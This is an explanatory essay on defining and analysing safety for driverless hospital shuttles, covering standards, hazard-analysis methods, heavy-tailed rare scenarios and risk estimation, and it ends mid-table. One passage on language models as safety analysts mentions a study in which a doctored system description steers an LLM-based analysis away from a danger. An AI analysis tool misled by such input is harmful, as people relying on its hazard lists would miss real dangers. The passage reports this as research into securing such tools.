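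The 2014 edition adds that "safe" really means being protected from recognised hazards that are likely to cause harm. This doesn't quite fit the Guide's own definition of safety. If the shuttles' software often fails to detect people pushing a drip stand, and nobody has noticed, the shuttles could count as safe until somebody recognises the hazard. Under the formal definition, they were never safe if the risk was more than society would tolerate. The formal definition seems better here, since the operator's ignorance doesn't protect patients, but it also means that an operator can never be certain of having met it.

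The 2014 edition is still in force as far as the records show. ISO/IEC confirmed it in July 2025, and IEC's *Guidelines for safety-related risk assessment and risk reduction for collaborative safety system*, published in February 2026, builds on it. The new guide is for standards on people and machines, including autonomous ones, that work together or share a space. Its goal is still tolerable risk, and it deals with risks from the machine, the people and the surroundings that change independently of one another while the machine is running.

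Official definitions do not determine how people use a word. For *What is safety?*, Raheemy, Sherratt and Hallowell (2025) put the title question to 518 people, mostly in North America and about half of them safety professionals, and found no single definition. The respondents were volunteers, and many worked in construction, utilities, or oil and gas, so the result may not apply to people who build driverless vehicles. "Risk" was the most prominent word in the answers, just ahead of "hazard", so the official idea has had at least some influence. Its exact wording is harder to remember, even for researchers. Raheemy and colleagues' list of definitions gives the 1999 wording as that of 2014.

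### Three standards for driverless vehicles

Koopman and Widen compare the definitions of safety in three car industry standards: the 2018 edition of ISO 26262, the 2022 edition of ISO 21448, and the 2023 edition of UL 4600, an American standard written specifically for autonomous vehicles.

| | ISO 26262 | ISO 21448 | UL 4600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Absence of unreasonable risk | The same, with an added term for risk from functional insufficiencies | Acceptable risk after mitigation, as defined in the safety case |
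| Risk | Probability of harm combined with its severity | The same | Probability of a loss combined with its severity |
| Main source of harm | Malfunctions | Functional insufficiencies | Wider, covering the whole system |
| What counts | Injury to people | Injury to people | Injury to people or animals, damage to property or the environment |

ISO 26262 calls a risk unreasonable if it is unacceptable in a certain context "according to valid societal moral concepts". This is close to Guide 51, but ISO 26262 limits "hazard" to sources of harm that come from malfunctioning behaviour, meaning a failure or behaviour the designers did not intend. If a shuttle's brake controller crashes and the shuttle rolls into a patient, the standard's definitions apply. If every part works as designed and the shuttle hits the patient because its designers never thought of drip stands, there is no malfunction,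 and so no hazard in this sense. Koopman and Widen point out that this definition tacitly assumes a system will be safe if it perfectly carries out its design intent.

ISO 21448 fills this gap. It keeps the definitions of safety and risk but ties "hazard" to dangerous behaviour of the vehicle, whatever the internal cause. It also adds the *safety of the intended functionality*, the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. Examples of these insufficiencies are a specification that leaves out drip stands and a camera that cannot pick out a thin metal pole at dusk. Either can remain harmless until a *triggering condition*, such as dusk, makes it cause dangerous behaviour.

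Engineers who follow ISO 21448 look for unknown dangerous scenarios and deal with them until the remaining risk is reasonable. The standard is based on the assumption that they can do this before the vehicle goes on sale. Koopman and Widen doubt this, because the dangers may be *heavy-tailed*, meaning that there are a great many kinds and each is very rare. Suppose the campus roads have 10,000 kinds of rare dangerous situation, and the fleet meets each kind once in 100 million kilometres on average. At 5,000 kilometres a day, the fleet would meet one every two days, nearly always of a new kind. Even if the engineers permanently fixed each kind the first time it appeared, they would have fixed less than 2 percent of them after a year.

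UL 4600 judges safety by the vehicle's overall risk and strongly recommends summing the risks from all hazards. Carmakers usually assess each hazard separately and call the vehicle safe when no single one poses an unreasonable risk, and ISO 26262 does not explicitly require them to calculate the total. Suppose the shuttles have 40 separate hazards, each reduced to one serious injury per 10 million operating hours. The fleet runs for about 180,000 hours a year, so any one hazard would seriously injure someone about once in 55 years, which sounds reasonable, but the 40 hazards together would do so about once every 1.4 years.

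UL 4600 also leaves more to the people who write the safety case, since they define what "safe" means for their vehicle and then argue that the vehicle meets the definition. Somebody has to choose a definition, and this approach makes the choice explicit. The danger is that a company will choose a definition its vehicle already meets. The standard offsets this a little with long lists of things to consider, and it requires companies to keep measuring safety after release.

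### Acceptable but not safe

Some philosophers object that a risk can be acceptable without being safe. People who escaped from slavery in the American South before the Civil War risked severe punishment and sometimes death. The risk was acceptable to them given what they were escaping from, but it would be absurd to call the escape safe. At least thirteen people died on failed Everest expeditions before Hillary and Norgay reached the summit in 1953, and the climbers who followed also accepted the danger without thinking that it had gone away. What people stand to gain affects whether a risk is acceptable, but it does not seem to affect whether the activity is safe.

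A defender of Guide 51 can answer that tolerable risk depends on the values of society, not on what one desperate person will accept. This answers the case of the fugitives but not the general point, because a whole society can also accept a danger for the sake of a benefit. If the hospital caught fire on an icy night, nearly everyone would want the shuttles to evacuate patients even though the shuttles might slide. Most people would call the fire a good reason to do something unsafe. Under the Guide's definition, the fire makes the shuttles safe, because it changes the context and society would tolerate the risk.

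This difficulty may be partly why the ISO/IEC Guide's list of factors that determine tolerable risk changed. The 1999 edition included "benefit to the user", which the 2014 edition omits. But the 2014 list still includes suitability for purpose and cost effectiveness, and both are hard to weigh without considering benefits.

The alternative is to define safety by the probability of losing something of value, without considering what anyone gains. The definition must then cover both things that are unlikely to cause a loss, such as a safe shuttle, and people who are unlikely to suffer one, such as a safe passenger. This distinction is useful for driverless vehicles. When a shuttle stops in front of the emergency entrance, its passengers may be safe, but the shuttle is not, because an ambulance cannot get past.

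However, this definition still requires judgement. People have to agree on what is valuable and how unlikely a loss must be, and it is hard to see how they could set the limit on likelihood for shuttles without considering what shuttles are for, since a limit of zero would ban them. The sensible compromise is probably for society to consider benefits when it sets the limit for a type of machine in normal use, but not to change the limit when an emergency justifies exceeding it. The evacuation would then count as unsafe even though it was the right decision.

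### Uncertainty about the estimate

In 2006, the philosophers Niklas Möller, Sven Ove Hansson and Martin Peterson distinguished absolute safety from relative safety. Something is absolutely safe only if it poses no risk, and relatively safe if its risk is low enough. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar distinction to sort the rules for driverless vehicles. Engineers nearly always mean relative safety, whereas dictionaries tend to define safety in absolute terms (the Cambridge Dictionary has "not in danger or at risk"). Some official documents use both concepts. Koopman and Widen cite an American military standard that defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury or damage. No weapon could meet that definition, and the standard's actual goal is acceptable risk.

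Relative safety raises a further problem, because in practice we can only estimate risk. In *Analysing Safety*, Möller (2005) objects to the traditional view that safety is simply the inverse of risk, a view that leaves out how good the estimate is. Möller's thesis, *Safety and decision-making* (2006), therefore makes uncertainty about our own knowledge part of the concept of safety.

Suppose two suppliers offer to sell shuttles to a hospital. The first supplier's shuttles have injured 20 people in 20 million kilometres, and the second's have injured one person in one million. Both have the same estimated risk of one injury per million kilometres. But with 95 percent confidence, the true rate is below 1.5 per million for the first supplier and below 4.7 for the second. Most buyers would call the first supplier's shuttles safer, so they must mean more by "safer" than a lower estimated risk.

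One could reply that the buyers are confusing the risk of harm with their grounds for confidence about it. If the true rates happen to be equal, a passenger is no more likely to be hurt in one shuttle than in the other, and only those grounds differ. Möller answers that a strictly objective concept of safety is out of reach, and that the nearest substitute is an *intersubjective* one, which depends on the evidence that people share. The reply seems right about the passenger's risk, but Möller's concept seems right for the buyers because they have only the evidence to go on.

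Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, reaches a similar conclusion from what engineers do. Decision theorists, like Knight, speak of *risk* only when the probabilities are known, and Hansson argues that people make almost every real decision under *uncertainty*. An engineer may know from experience how often a component fails, but not whether it will fail at the same rate in a new machine, how people will behave around that machine, or what unforeseen types of failure may occur. Engineers take precautions against these unknowns too, so they cannot be aiming only at a low calculated risk.

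The risk researcher Terje Aven replied in 2009 that a wider concept of risk solves the problem. If risk includes uncertainty about what will happen, as well as probabilities, then an uncertain estimate itself means more risk, and "safe" can go back to meaning that the risk is acceptable. Some official definitions use this wider concept. Nolte and colleagues quote the most general one, from the risk management standard ISO 31000, which defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives".

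Some of the uncertainty can be included in an ordinary probability. Suppose engineers calculate that a failure will happen once in a billion hours, but think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that they are wrong and the true rate is once in 100,000 hours. The overall probability is then about 11 in a billion per hour, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake. But the one-in-a-thousand figure is a guess. Hansson finds it hard to see how a calculation could accurately correct for the possibility that it is wrong, and guessing how reliable the first guess is would not help much.

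Aven's reply therefore defends the definition of safety by accounting for uncertainty in the definition of risk, which may be a good place for it. The hospital needs the uncertainty to be stated somewhere, so anyone who keeps Guide 51's narrower definition of risk has to report, next to each estimate, how much evidence supports it.

### Safety as a set of constraints

Koopman and Widen want a larger change. They start from incidents on American roads, mostly with robotaxis in San Francisco. In one, another car hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a robotaxi, which braked hard but struck the pedestrian too. After stopping, the robotaxi lost track of the person underneath and pulled over, which is normally how such a vehicle reaches a safe state, dragging the pedestrian along. Another robotaxi entered a junction on a green light and collided with a fire engine that was crossing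 on red with its siren on. A third was following a long articulated bus, tracked only the front half and drove into the back.

The existing definition of safety already covers these three crashes, because each was a physical collision and ISO 21448 addresses vehicles that misunderstand a scene. The case for a new definition depends on other incidents, in which the vehicle hit nobody or the problem was a pattern of events rather than a single one. Robotaxis have blocked fire engines and driven into closed emergency scenes, and one got stuck in wet concrete at a construction site.

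Harm can also shift from one group to another. Of the 74 incidents that San Francisco's fire department reported, 11 (about 15 percent) happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district. The district is also one of the busiest in the country for emergency crews, so robotaxis did not necessarily behave worse there, but residents bear the delays either way. In another case, US regulators investigated a driver-assistance system after at least 14 collisions with emergency vehicles that injured 15 people and killed one. The eventual recall was based on the pattern of crashes because no one could reproduce a specific fault.

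A fall in total deaths can hide this kind of shift. Koopman and Widen imagine that driverless cars halve the number of road deaths but double the number of pedestrians killed. Suppose 100 people a year die on a city's roads, 20 of them pedestrians. After the change, 50 people die, 40 of them pedestrians, while deaths among everyone else fall from 80 to 10. Pedestrians would have good reason to object, particularly if they cannot afford the new cars.

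Koopman and Widen therefore propose that a system has acceptable safety when a safety case shows that it meets all its *safety constraints*. A safety constraint is a limit that stakeholders' requirements place on risk or on other aspects of the system. Keeping the total risk reasonable would normally be one constraint among several. Others could limit the risk to a particular group or require the vehicle to obey traffic law. A vehicle that rolls through stop signs would fail even if a study found that doing so prevented some rear-end collisions.

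They also broaden the definitions of two older terms. A *loss* is any adverse outcome, including damage to the system itself and negative effects on society, and *risk* combines the probability of a loss, or of a pattern of losses, with its importance to stakeholders. They would drop the phrase "for a given environment" from the definition of a safety case, because an autonomous vehicle has to cope when it is outside that environment. They would prefer that people not use "safe" on its own, which is close to Guide 51's old advice.

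Constraints are more practical than a full risk analysis. No car company can predict every way a stationary robotaxi might disrupt a city's emergency services, but its engineers can program the vehicle to leave the traffic lane whenever a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, regardless of the collision risk the software calculates. On the campus, a similar rule could keep shuttles off a road where another shuttle is already stuck.

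The proposal is probably too broad in some cases. Koopman and Widen count it as a safety problem if robotaxis draw passengers away from buses and trains, which are much safer than cars. More people might die as a result, but this has more to do with fares and transport policy than with robotaxi design, and an engineer writing a safety case could do very little about it. Koopman and Widen concede that vehicle designers cannot be expected to assess every risk of this kind in advance.

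### Whether the old definition was wide enough

Nolte and colleagues agree with much of the diagnosis. They object mainly that no new definition of risk is needed, because existing ones can already cover more than physical or monetary harm. If the hospital's objectives include ambulances arriving on time, then uncertainty about whether a shuttle will be in the way is a risk to that objective under ISO 31000. They also think that "loss" mostly moves the complexity to another word, because it describes the effects of a harm instead of the harm itself.

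One proposal keeps the usual definition of risk but widens "harm" to include any violation of what stakeholders value, such as physical wellbeing, mobility or respect for the law. Stakeholders can rank these values and trade them off. For example, an extremely cautious shuttle would injure very few people but provide little transport, so its designers have to balance physical wellbeing against mobility.

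Koopman and Widen had already considered whether people could read the old terms more broadly. They expect companies that mainly want to comply with a standard to choose whichever reading costs least, and they argue that a standard should state its intended meaning explicitly. This is a good answer to the suggestion that the old terms are broad enough, but it does not count against Nolte and colleagues' own proposal, which would also put the broader meaning in writing.

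The two proposals differ in what they allow engineers to trade off. If engineers balance mobility against wellbeing, a large enough gain in mobility could in principle justify a few more blocked ambulances. A constraint on blocked ambulances rules that out, however many passengers the shuttles carry. The constraint seems fairer when the harm falls on people who get nothing in return, such as a patient waiting in the ambulance.

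Constraints can conflict, though. A shuttle on a narrow road with an ambulance behind it may be able to make way only by driving onto a pavement where people are walking. Someone then has to rank the constraints, which brings back the weighing they were supposed to prevent. Constraints also cannot be absolute, because the hospital cannot be certain that a shuttle will never block an ambulance, just as it cannot be certain that one will never hit a pedestrian. It would have to set a limit such as "delays an ambulance by more than a minute at most once in ten years". This limit is still a tolerable risk, but it applies separately to the people in the ambulance, so the operator cannot make up for exceeding it by injuring fewer people elsewhere.

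## Identifying what could cause harm

The hospital can apply its risk limits only to hazards that somebody has thought of, so the first practical step is to list them. Engineers start with a description of the system, its intended use and the misuse they can reasonably expect. From this they identify the hazards and record the situations in which each could hurt someone.

Analysts will probably overlook whatever the system's description leaves out. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) attributes many failures of complex systems to engineers drawing the system's boundary too narrowly. If the hospital's engineers describe a shuttle as a vehicle with sensors and brakes, they will think of collisions but may miss that an ambulance could get stuck behind it. A better description includes the control centre, the mobile network, the other traffic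 and the patients.

Foreseeable misuse includes mistakes by the people who supervise the machine. *Safety assurance under uncertainty* (Burton, 2022) gives the example of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The software did not recognise the pedestrian correctly, and the safety driver did not notice the problem. Burton calls the driver's lapse indirect misuse, because people who watch a machine that nearly always works tend to become complacent. The shuttles have no safety driver, but the control centre's staff could become complacent in the same way. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) includes in its scope remote operators and back offices whose messages can affect what a vehicle does.

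### From the parts upward

*Failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA) starts with the parts. The analysts divide the system into components, list the ways each one could fail, and work out the causes and consequences of each failure. For the shuttle, the first few rows might look like this:

| Part | Failure mode | Effect | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser scanner | Mud covers the lens | Software detects obstacles late or not at all | Shuttle hits a pedestrian |
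| Door sensor | Reports a clear doorway when someone is in it | Door closes too early | Passenger falls |
| Radio link | Drops out | Shuttle stops where it is | Ambulance cannot get past |

The analysts then score each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to get a *risk priority number*, which helps them decide what to fix first.

FMEA is good at making people go through every part, including dull ones like door sensors. It is less good at finding combinations of failures, because each row deals with one part. It also gives little help in finding hazards that arise when nothing has failed. The engineers could add a row for "software overlooks a pedestrian", but the table would not help them think of the drip stand at dusk.

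### From the accident downward

*Fault tree analysis*, which Bell Laboratories developed in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile, works backward from an accident or dangerous event to its causes. Analysts ask what could bring the event about, and keep asking until they reach causes they do not need to break down further. They join the causes with AND where all are necessary and OR where any one is enough.

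Suppose the event is that a shuttle fails to detect a person in its path. The shuttle has a camera and a laser scanner, and either can detect people without the other, so both have to miss the person. The camera misses the person if its lens is dirty (c) or if the computer that processes its images has frozen (p). The scanner misses the person if its own lens is dirty (s) or, because it uses the same computer, if p occurs. The tree is then

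(c OR p) AND (s OR p) = p OR (c AND s)

The right-hand side gives the *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of causes that can produce the event. One set is two dirty lenses, and the other is the frozen computer alone. The shuttle seemed to have two independent ways of detecting people, but the tree shows that a frozen computer disables both, which is a common-cause failure.

A fault tree contains only what the analysts put into it, though. A passing lorry could splash mud on both lenses at once, but the formula treats the two as separate events unless the analysts account for that possibility. They also have to know which accident to start from. Fault trees are especially effective for systems made mostly of hardware, according to *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025), a paper on control centres for ships.

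### From unsafe control actions

The computer scientist Nancy Leveson developed *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) from 2004 onwards to address accidents that can happen even when every part works. Bloomfield and Rushby count Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes among the disasters caused by unexpected interactions between parts, sometimes set off by a single fault. Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. In her account, an accident happens when whoever or whatever controls a process fails to keep it within safe limits.

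The analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent and which states of the whole system could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who controls what. On the campus, the control centre gives instructions to the shuttle's software, which controls the motor, brakes and doors, while sensor readings and status reports travel back up. In the third step, the analysts take each control action and ask in what context it could be unsafe, using four fixed types. For the command to pull over and stop, they might find:

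| Type of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not giving the command causes a hazard | The shuttle drives on although ice has covered its sensors |
| Giving the command causes a hazard | The shuttle stops in front of the emergency entrance |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The shuttle opens its doors before it has stopped |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The shuttle moves off while a patient with a walking frame is still getting out |

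The last step is to work out how each unsafe action could happen. The shuttle might stop at the emergency entrance because its map shows an empty kerb there and its software receives no alerts about approaching ambulances. No part has failed, so an FMEA could easily miss this. The analysts can now write a requirement, for example that shuttles must never choose that kerb as a stopping place.

Leveson and Thomas claim in their handbook for the method that the four types cover every case. That may be true, but analysts still have to think of the contexts. An analyst who has never seen a patient get off a bus with a walking frame could go through all four types and leave the last row empty.

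### Comparing what the methods find

The best-controlled comparison, *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015), divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods to derive software safety requirements, applying each method to a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes, and a device that warns pilots of nearby aircraft.

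| | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of requirements found | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of requirement types found | 70% | 60% | 30% |
| Average time (minutes) | 116 | 94 | 88 |

Students found about 36 percent more requirements with STPA than with FMEA and took about 23 percent longer, so the extra time seems to have been worthwhile. They had only two hours for each task, and some may have run out of time using STPA. They were also beginners, and the averages come from only three group reports per method.

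Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first row "recall", which normally means the share of everything to be found. Here it is each method's share of everything the students reported with any of the methods, and the three figures add up to 100 percent. A requirement that every group missed does not lower any method's score. Most comparisons of this kind have the same weakness, because nobody has a complete list of hazards to check the answers against.

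Experienced analysts may find smaller differences. *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* (Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues, 2023) compared STPA with *HAZOP* (hazard and operability study), a method from the chemical industry. A HAZOP team considers what would happen if each function of a system deviated from its design, using guide words such as "more", "less", "early" and "late". The system studied, which is similar to the hospital's shuttles, was a fleet of driverless container carriers sharing a port's roads with trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. Three researchers applied STPA and two applied HAZOP. The two groups took about the same time and found mostly similar problems.

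In *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026), engineers identified eight hazards for driverless depot vehicles by asking what would happen if each function stopped working, worked intermittently, or did more or less than intended. For a shuttle's brakes, doing more than intended could mean stopping so hard that standing passengers fall over, a hazard that is easy to overlook when the main worry is brakes that don't work.

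Heikkilä and colleagues found one important difference between HAZOP and STPA. In HAZOP, accidents come from departures from the design, so the method does not help much when the design is wrong. Koopman and Widen made the same complaint about ISO 26262. STPA helps with flawed designs, and it also makes analysts ask whether anyone would notice if a command was never carried out.

Researchers have also tried these methods on AI systems, with encouraging but more limited results. In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied both FMEA and STPA to text-to-image software. They held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who build or evaluate such software, then examined how developers prepare the training data, how they combine the model with other software, and how artists use the result. With both methods, the team found social and ethical problems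 as well as technical ones, although neither method was designed for that and the team had little information about how the model works internally. However, the lead author did all six analyses, which took 10 to 12 hours each, so findings from one could have influenced the next.

Bloomfield and Rushby report that Jatho and colleagues used STPA on a system that monitors drug prescriptions and on face recognition in criminal justice, and found previously unrecognised hazards in both. They still want new methods of hazard analysis designed for AI. One attempt is DeepSTPA, which also covers how developers build a learning system. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), which introduces DeepSTPA, reports that the method found hazards ordinary STPA missed, but was more complex and took more time. This is unsurprising because DeepSTPA examines more control actions and its inventors made the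 comparison themselves.

This evidence is too weak to show which method is best. STPA looks like the best starting point for the shuttles, because so much of what could go wrong involves software and interactions between the fleet and the control centre. The hospital would still want an FMEA for the brakes and doors, and a fault tree for any accident that two or more precautions are supposed to prevent.

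### Language models as analysts

All these methods take many hours of skilled work, but language models can produce hazard lists in minutes. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, built a free tool that uses language models to fill in parts of an STPA. They tested it on analyses that engineers and researchers had already made and reported high accuracy.

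*Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models listed unsafe control actions and researchers compared the lists with known answers. Asking up to four times and pooling the results raised recall quickly at first, but it levelled off at about 92 percent for every model, leaving about 8 in every 100 unsafe control actions unidentified. Meanwhile, a growing share of the listed items was wrong. Further independent queries could filter out many of the wrong items but would not recover the missing actions, because repeated queries to the same model can share the same gaps.

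The largest test so far, *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging. It collected 3,000 hazard analyses from industrial car projects and tried nine language models on 1,000 of them. All the cases concerned a car that drives forward when it should not. Given the driving situation, the models had to describe the hazardous event, the resulting hazard and the people at risk. Another language model scored the answers against those of certified engineers, and its scores agreed well with the engineers' own ratings on a sample of 180.

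The models were very good at naming the people at risk, with most scores above 0.9 out of 1. They were poor at describing how the accident would unfold in the given situation, where the best score was 0.2. Wu and colleagues say that the models often produce plausible accounts of hazards, which may be true, but these scores suggest that many plausible accounts differ from what the engineers wrote. A typical answer left out details such as a bend, a slippery surface or poor visibility. In one case the engineers had written of a downhill road and a car 33 metres ahead, and the model described a straight road and a rear-end collision. (The summary of the scenario that Wu and colleagues print does not mention a slope, so the model may not deserve all the blame.)

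The models did worse still when they had to classify the risk, which is part of the next step. The best scored 0.26 out of 1, and a few simple rules beat five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Asking the models to reason step by step made a dangerous error more common. They put 41 percent of the cases that needed special safety measures into the class that needs none, up from 15 percent.

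*SAFARI* also leaves out the hardest part of the job, which is thinking of what could go wrong. The models were told at the start what had gone wrong with the car, so the test did not show whether they would have thought of it themselves. A language model may still be useful to the hospital as an extra participant that can keep suggesting hazards without tiring, provided that people who know the campus check its suggestions and keep looking for hazards it has missed.

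Safety analysis tools can also introduce hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to software that uses language models for safety analysis. The problems it identifies include a report issued with unresolved errors and a doctored system description that steers the analysis away from a danger.

### Known and unknown scenarios

A hazard such as "the shuttle overlooks a pedestrian" can arise in countless ways, so engineers also need to list the scenarios in which it happens. ISO 21448, the standard for vehicles that can be dangerous without a malfunction, sorts scenarios by whether the developers know of them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour:

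| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A visitor crosses in daylight | A patient pushes a drip stand across the road at dusk |
| Unknown | A brass band plays on the lawn | Balloons tied to a wheelchair hide the person in it |

The examples in the bottom row are no longer unknown once someone writes them down, but balloons would have been an unknown for a team that had never considered them.

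*STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes how developers try to shrink both hazardous groups. They specify the vehicle and its operational design domain, look for functional insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them, and estimate the risk. If the risk is unreasonable, they change the design or restrict the vehicle's use. The hospital might fit a better camera, or stop the shuttles at dusk. Once the known scenarios look acceptable, developers search for unknown ones, for example by driving on real roads or varying conditions in a simulator. Any dangerous scenario they find moves into the known group, where they can deal with it. They keep searching after release and repeat the procedure from the start when they discover something new.

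Counting scenarios is a poor way to measure progress. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) stresses that the size of each group in the standard's diagrams represents the number of scenarios, not their risk. One dangerous scenario that happens daily on the campus adds up to 365 occurrences a year, while 1,000 scenarios that each happen once a century add up to only ten. Developers can evaluate known scenarios one by one, but for unknown ones they have to show statistically that the remaining risk is low enough. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard offers 16 methods for evaluating that risk but no figures for how many hazardous scenarios exist or how often they occur.

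Even a perfect search under ISO 21448 would leave gaps in the hospital's list, because the standard excludes the faults that ISO 26262 covers. It also excludes cyberattacks, which need their own threat analysis.

### Why the list is never complete

There is no end to the unexpected things a vehicle could meet. Ed Olson, who runs the driverless-vehicle company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew (2026) the example of a mirror ball away from a dance floor. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues point out in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (2019) that it is always possible to find another type of scenario.

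Ordinary things can also combine in new ways. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman compares a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign with a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole. In the first case a car should stop and then drive on, but in the second it should wait until the worker turns the sign round. If the campus had 200 ordinary features, such as wheelchairs, puddles and parked vans, they would form 19,900 possible pairs and more than 1.3 million groups of three.

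The dangers missing from a list may together be common enough to matter, even if each is extremely rare. This is the heavy-tail argument, on which Koopman and Widen based their doubts about ISO 21448. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) describes two imaginary worlds in which a driverless car meets a dangerous surprise once in a million miles. In the first, there are 100 kinds of surprise, and each occurs once in 100 million miles. In the second, there are 100,000 kinds, and each occurs once in 100 billion miles. Developers test the car for a billion miles in each world and fix every problem they see.

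They encounter about 1,000 surprises in both worlds. In the first, they see each kind about ten times, and with luck they fix everything. In the second, they see only about 1 percent of the kinds, so even after they fix those, the car meets a dangerous surprise once in 1.01 million miles instead of once in a million. To halve the original rate, they would have to drive about 69 billion miles, nearly eight times the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated for estimating the death rate precisely. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that finding enough of the unknown hazardous scenarios may cost more than anyone can afford.

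The argument depends on each fix removing exactly one kind of surprise. Retraining the shuttles to recognise drip stands may also make them better at recognising crutches, in which case progress would be faster. But some fixes do not solve even the problem they were meant for. Koopman cites a March 2026 report about a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses.

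Koopman claims that developers must catch enough rare cases for people to accept the remaining risk, not that they must catch every one. In 2018, Koopman's slide calling the real world heavy-tailed still had a question mark. Companies have since spent tens of billions of dollars, and Koopman now thinks the problem will probably not be solved in the foreseeable future. The hospital needs to know how bad the problem is on its own roads.

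### Estimating what is missing

A statistical method named after Alan Turing and I. J. Good can help. Linguists use it for words, because even a very long text does not contain every word in the language. The obvious way to estimate how common a word is, as Gale and Sampson (1995) describe in *Good-Turing Frequency Estimation Without Tears*, is to divide the number of times it occurs by the length of the sample. But this gives a frequency of zero for every word that has not turned up yet. The *Good-Turing estimate* uses the words that have turned up exactly once to estimate how often new ones will appear:

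chance that the next item is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of items

Suppose the control centre has logged 1,000 unusual events and sorted them into kinds, and 120 of the events are the only one of their kind. The estimate is that about 12 percent (120/1,000) of the next events will be of new kinds. Hsu (2025) gives an intuitive reason why this works in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*. If you take each event out of the log in turn and look for another of the same kind among the remaining 999, you will find none exactly 120 times. The share of new kinds will fall slowly as the log grows.

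The estimate also differs between Koopman's two worlds, although developers in both have seen about 1,000 surprises after a billion miles. In the first world, hardly any kind of surprise has occurred only once, so the estimate is close to zero. In the second, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises are the only one of their kind, so the estimate is 99 percent. Developers who keep seeing new problems should therefore be much more worried than developers who keep seeing the same ones, even if the totals are equal.

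The formula assumes that events are independent and that conditions stay the same. A new building site on the campus could bring situations that the old log doesn't cover. If three shuttles pass the same mirror ball and it is logged as three events, a unique event will look like a common one and the estimate will be too low. The estimate also depends on how finely the staff sort events. If they file everything from balloons to fallen branches under "object in road", the number of kinds seen once will drop even though the road is no more predictable.

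New kinds of events may be harmless. If one in 50 of them could hurt somebody, about one unusual event in 400 would be both new and dangerous. Finding the proportion that are dangerous is harder than counting kinds, partly because the log contains only events that the software or the staff noticed. If a shuttle fails to detect a patient and happens to miss them by half a metre, it may record an uneventful trip.

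## Assessing how likely and how severe the harm is

Once the hospital has a list of hazards, it has to work out how much each one matters. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduce the job to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does happen. The answer is a list of scenarios, each with a probability and a measure of damage. Kaplan and Garrick treat the whole list as the risk, rather than any single number calculated from it.

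### One missed pedestrian

Suppose a shuttle fails to detect a pedestrian in its path. Engineers can break this scenario into steps and estimate each one, here with invented figures.

| Step | Estimate | Result for one shuttle in a year |
|---|---|---|
| The shuttle has to brake for a pedestrian | 100,000 times a year | 100,000 encounters |
| The software misses the pedestrian | 1 in 100,000 | 1 person missed |
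| The pedestrian cannot step clear | 0.1 | 0.1 people hit |
| The collision causes a serious injury | 0.2 | 0.02 serious injuries |

One shuttle would seriously injure somebody about once in 50 years, so fifty shuttles would do so about once a year. Even if that rate is exactly right, about 37 percent of years will pass without a serious injury and about 8 percent will have three or more, assuming the injuries happen independently. A first year without a serious injury is therefore weak evidence that the engineers overestimated the risk.

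Because the engineers multiply the four figures, an error in any one of them changes the answer by the same factor. If the software misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, the fleet seriously injures ten people a year. If it misses one in a million, the fleet seriously injures one person in ten years. The chance of serious injury matters less, because it is already 0.2 and cannot exceed 1, so underestimating it could make the answer at most five times too low. Engineers with limited time should probably check the miss rate first.

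The estimate can also be wrong even when every figure is right on average. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, warns that the factors in a risk assessment may be correlated. On the campus, the people whom the software finds hardest to recognise may also be the slowest to get out of the way. Suppose that one encounter in ten involves a patient with a walking aid. The software misses 5.5 in 100,000 of these patients and 0.5 in 100,000 of everyone else, and 55 percent of the patients cannot step clear, compared with 5 percent of everyone else. On average, the software still misses 1 person in 100,000, and 10 percent of people still cannot step clear. But the fleet now hits about 16 people a year instead of 5, and seriously injures more than three instead of one. The engineers have to do the calculation separately for each group to find this out.

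### What an average hides

Multiplying probability by damage, as in the boiler example, gives the *expected loss*. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a page in an engineering textbook, writes it as

E(d) = p × d

where p is the probability of an event per year and d is the damage it does. For several scenarios, engineers add up the products. Here is a short list for the fleet, with two invented scenarios added to the pedestrian accident:

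| Scenario | Frequency | Seriously injured | Expected injuries a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shuttle hits a pedestrian it has missed | Once a year | 1 | 1 |
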